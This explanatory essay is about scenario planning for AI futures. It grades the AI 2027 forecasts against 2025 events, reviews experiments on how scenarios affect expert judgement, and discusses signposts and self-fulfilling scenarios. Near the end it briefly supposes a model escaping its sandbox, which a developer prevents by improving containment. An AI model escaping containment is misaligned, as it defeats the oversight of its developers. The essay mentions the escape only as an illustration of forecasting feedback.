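| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Date of a $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |
| Growth in compute | – | Mostly on pace |
| AI's speed-up of software research | – | Behind |

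The overall figure depends on how the predictions are grouped. Seven of the 15 concerned compute, and averaging all 15 gives 75%. The AI Futures Project preferred to average by category, because it is less sure about what a given amount of compute will achieve than about how much compute there will be.

The scenario's inputs therefore arrived roughly on time, but its central driver, AI's effect on AI research, fell short. This is partly a measurement problem. The AI Futures Project now thinks AI was speeding up research less in early 2025 than it had assumed, so its estimate for the end of the year is close to the level it first assumed for the start. In a reply to a reader, it says that the speed-up grew significantly during 2025 and that the grade may be unfairly harsh. The data on this driver are among the worst, even though it matters most to the scenario.

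Revenue exceeded the prediction while the coding score fell short of it, and a comment on the blog Second Thoughts says revenue has since moved further above the prediction. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which forecasters made the same two errors. They expected a score of 88% on the coding test by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81%, and they underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half. One coding test is a narrow measure of capability, but the mismatch supports the British decision to vary adoption separately.

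The close race matters for the plot as well, because it leaves the leading company little time to pause for safety work.

The authors graded themselves, and they admit that some of the qualitative predictions were easy. The grade also covers only the period through the end of 2025, so it leaves out the stronger systems of 2026. The scenario has AI advance from fully automating coding to superintelligence in 2027. At 65% of the scenario's pace, that advance would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The project later moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in compute and staff. An exercise that ends in 2030 should therefore still treat automated AI research as unsettled.

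### Experiments on judgement

A set of drivers can match events fairly well without helping anyone to decide. There is little evidence that scenarios improve decisions, and Abdelwahed and his co-authors describe the evidence that scenarios counter bias as mixed. In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) found only three experiments on managerial judgement in the literature, all with students. In one from 1993, MBA students gave wider ranges around their forecasts after using scenarios, which suggests they had become less confident. In another, from 1996, psychology undergraduates became more confident than a control group. In the third, from 2013, participants showed less framing bias (the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently) and rated their own decisions as better.

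Phadnis and his co-authors ran their own studies with professionals who were advising American transport agencies on real investments for the next 30 years. The procedure was as follows:

1. A few days before the workshop, each expert said whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were.
2. The researchers assigned each expert at random to one of three or four scenarios, balancing the groups by type of employer.
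3. In the morning, each group discussed its scenario and rated how useful the investments would be in it. The experts then answered the original questions again.
4. In the afternoon, everyone compared the ratings from all the scenarios and answered a third time.

The first study covered 16 investments at a state transport department and produced 343 pairs of answers from before and after the workshop. In 55% of the pairs, the expert changed the recommendation, their confidence in it, or both. The share of "yes" answers fell from 80% to 73%, but the distribution of confidence did not change significantly (p = 0.13). The second study covered 15 investments at a seaport and produced 285 pairs. In this study, 69% of the judgements changed, but average confidence was 0.811 before the workshop and 0.814 after (p = 0.98).

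The scenarios therefore had no consistent effect on confidence, but they did affect the recommendations. Experts favoured an investment more if it was useful in their scenario and less if it was not. They also preferred more flexible options after seeing several scenarios. The studies had no control group, so a day of discussion with other experts might have produced some of these changes without any scenarios. The studies also cannot show whether the new judgements were better, because nobody will know for decades which investments were wise.

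The result still matters for the choice of drivers, because if experts move towards the options that do well in the scenarios they read, the designers influence the advice by deciding what those scenarios vary. A set of scenarios in which chips are always plentiful will probably make building a data centre look better than it should.

Other experiments suggest that scenarios can do harm. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, calls their benefits for forecast accuracy "only circumstantial". In one experiment it describes, scenarios made forecasts less accurate and moved production orders further from the best quantity. The worse orders matter more than the lost accuracy, because orders are decisions and accuracy isn't the main purpose of scenarios. In another experiment, seeing an opposing scenario made forecasters more confident in their initial predictions. None of these experiments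 compared one choice of drivers with another, so there is no direct experimental evidence that decisive drivers lead to better decisions.

### Knowing when to choose again

Signposts help planners notice that a driver has moved. The Government Office for Science tells readers to ask how they would know they were heading for one of its futures and what they would need to measure. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering any plan that assumes AGI is far off if AI systems either complete several-week software projects on their own or substantially automate more than half of AI research. Outsiders can test the first condition, but only developers have good data on the second, and competition may discourage them from sharing it.

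A signpost is informative only if it rarely appears when the driver hasn't moved. Suppose a ministry thinks there is a 20% chance that the US will refuse its chip licence. Its signpost is a refusal to a neighbouring country, which it expects with 80% probability if its own refusal is coming and 10% if not. Seeing the signpost raises the chance of its own refusal to

$$\frac{0.2 \times 0.8}{0.2 \times 0.8 + 0.8 \times 0.1} \approx 67\%.$$

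A hostile speech by an American official might be just as likely before a refusal, but 40% likely even when no refusal follows. Hearing one would raise the chance of a refusal only to 33%.

The signpost must also appear early enough for the ministry to act on it. If the ministry checks once a year and needs four months to change its plans, it could respond 16 months after the signpost appears. Even at METR's long-run doubling time of seven months, the length of task that AI can complete would grow almost fivefold in that time. Sarma and his co-authors argue that annual assessments will be too slow if AI transforms the economy in the late 2020s.

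Sometimes planners only need to move to a different scenario in the same set. They should choose new drivers if an old one is settled, if events have gone beyond its range, or if something important happens that no driver covers, as with OpenAI's pauses. They should also choose new drivers if the decision changes. For example, once the ministry's chips have arrived, export licences no longer determine whether it can open the data centre, and the price of electricity may matter more.

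### When a scenario changes what it describes

Reading a scenario may change how people act. Daniel Kokotajlo's *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021) described how AI might develop over the next five years. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* reports that the piece attracted notice and OpenAI hired him a year later. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project.

Scenarios also influence later scenarios. CFG took early ideas for its parameters from Kokotajlo's piece, used the compute projections in *AI 2027* as a benchmark, and received comments from two of that scenario's authors. Two of CFG's other advisers, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Hamish Hobbs, also advised on the British update. Agreement between the three sets about which drivers matter is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if they had been developed independently.

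The effect on governments could be more serious. Suppose each of two governments will start a crash AI programme if it thinks there is more than a 40% chance that the other has one. Both put the chance at 30%, so neither starts. Then a vivid story about an arms race persuades both that the chance is 45%. Both start programmes, which makes the story look like an accurate forecast.

A warning can prevent the outcome it describes. If a developer reads a scenario about a model escaping and then improves its sandboxing in time, the escape never happens, and a later reviewer may conclude that the scenario was built on the wrong driver. Reviewers should therefore find out who read the scenario and what they did in response.
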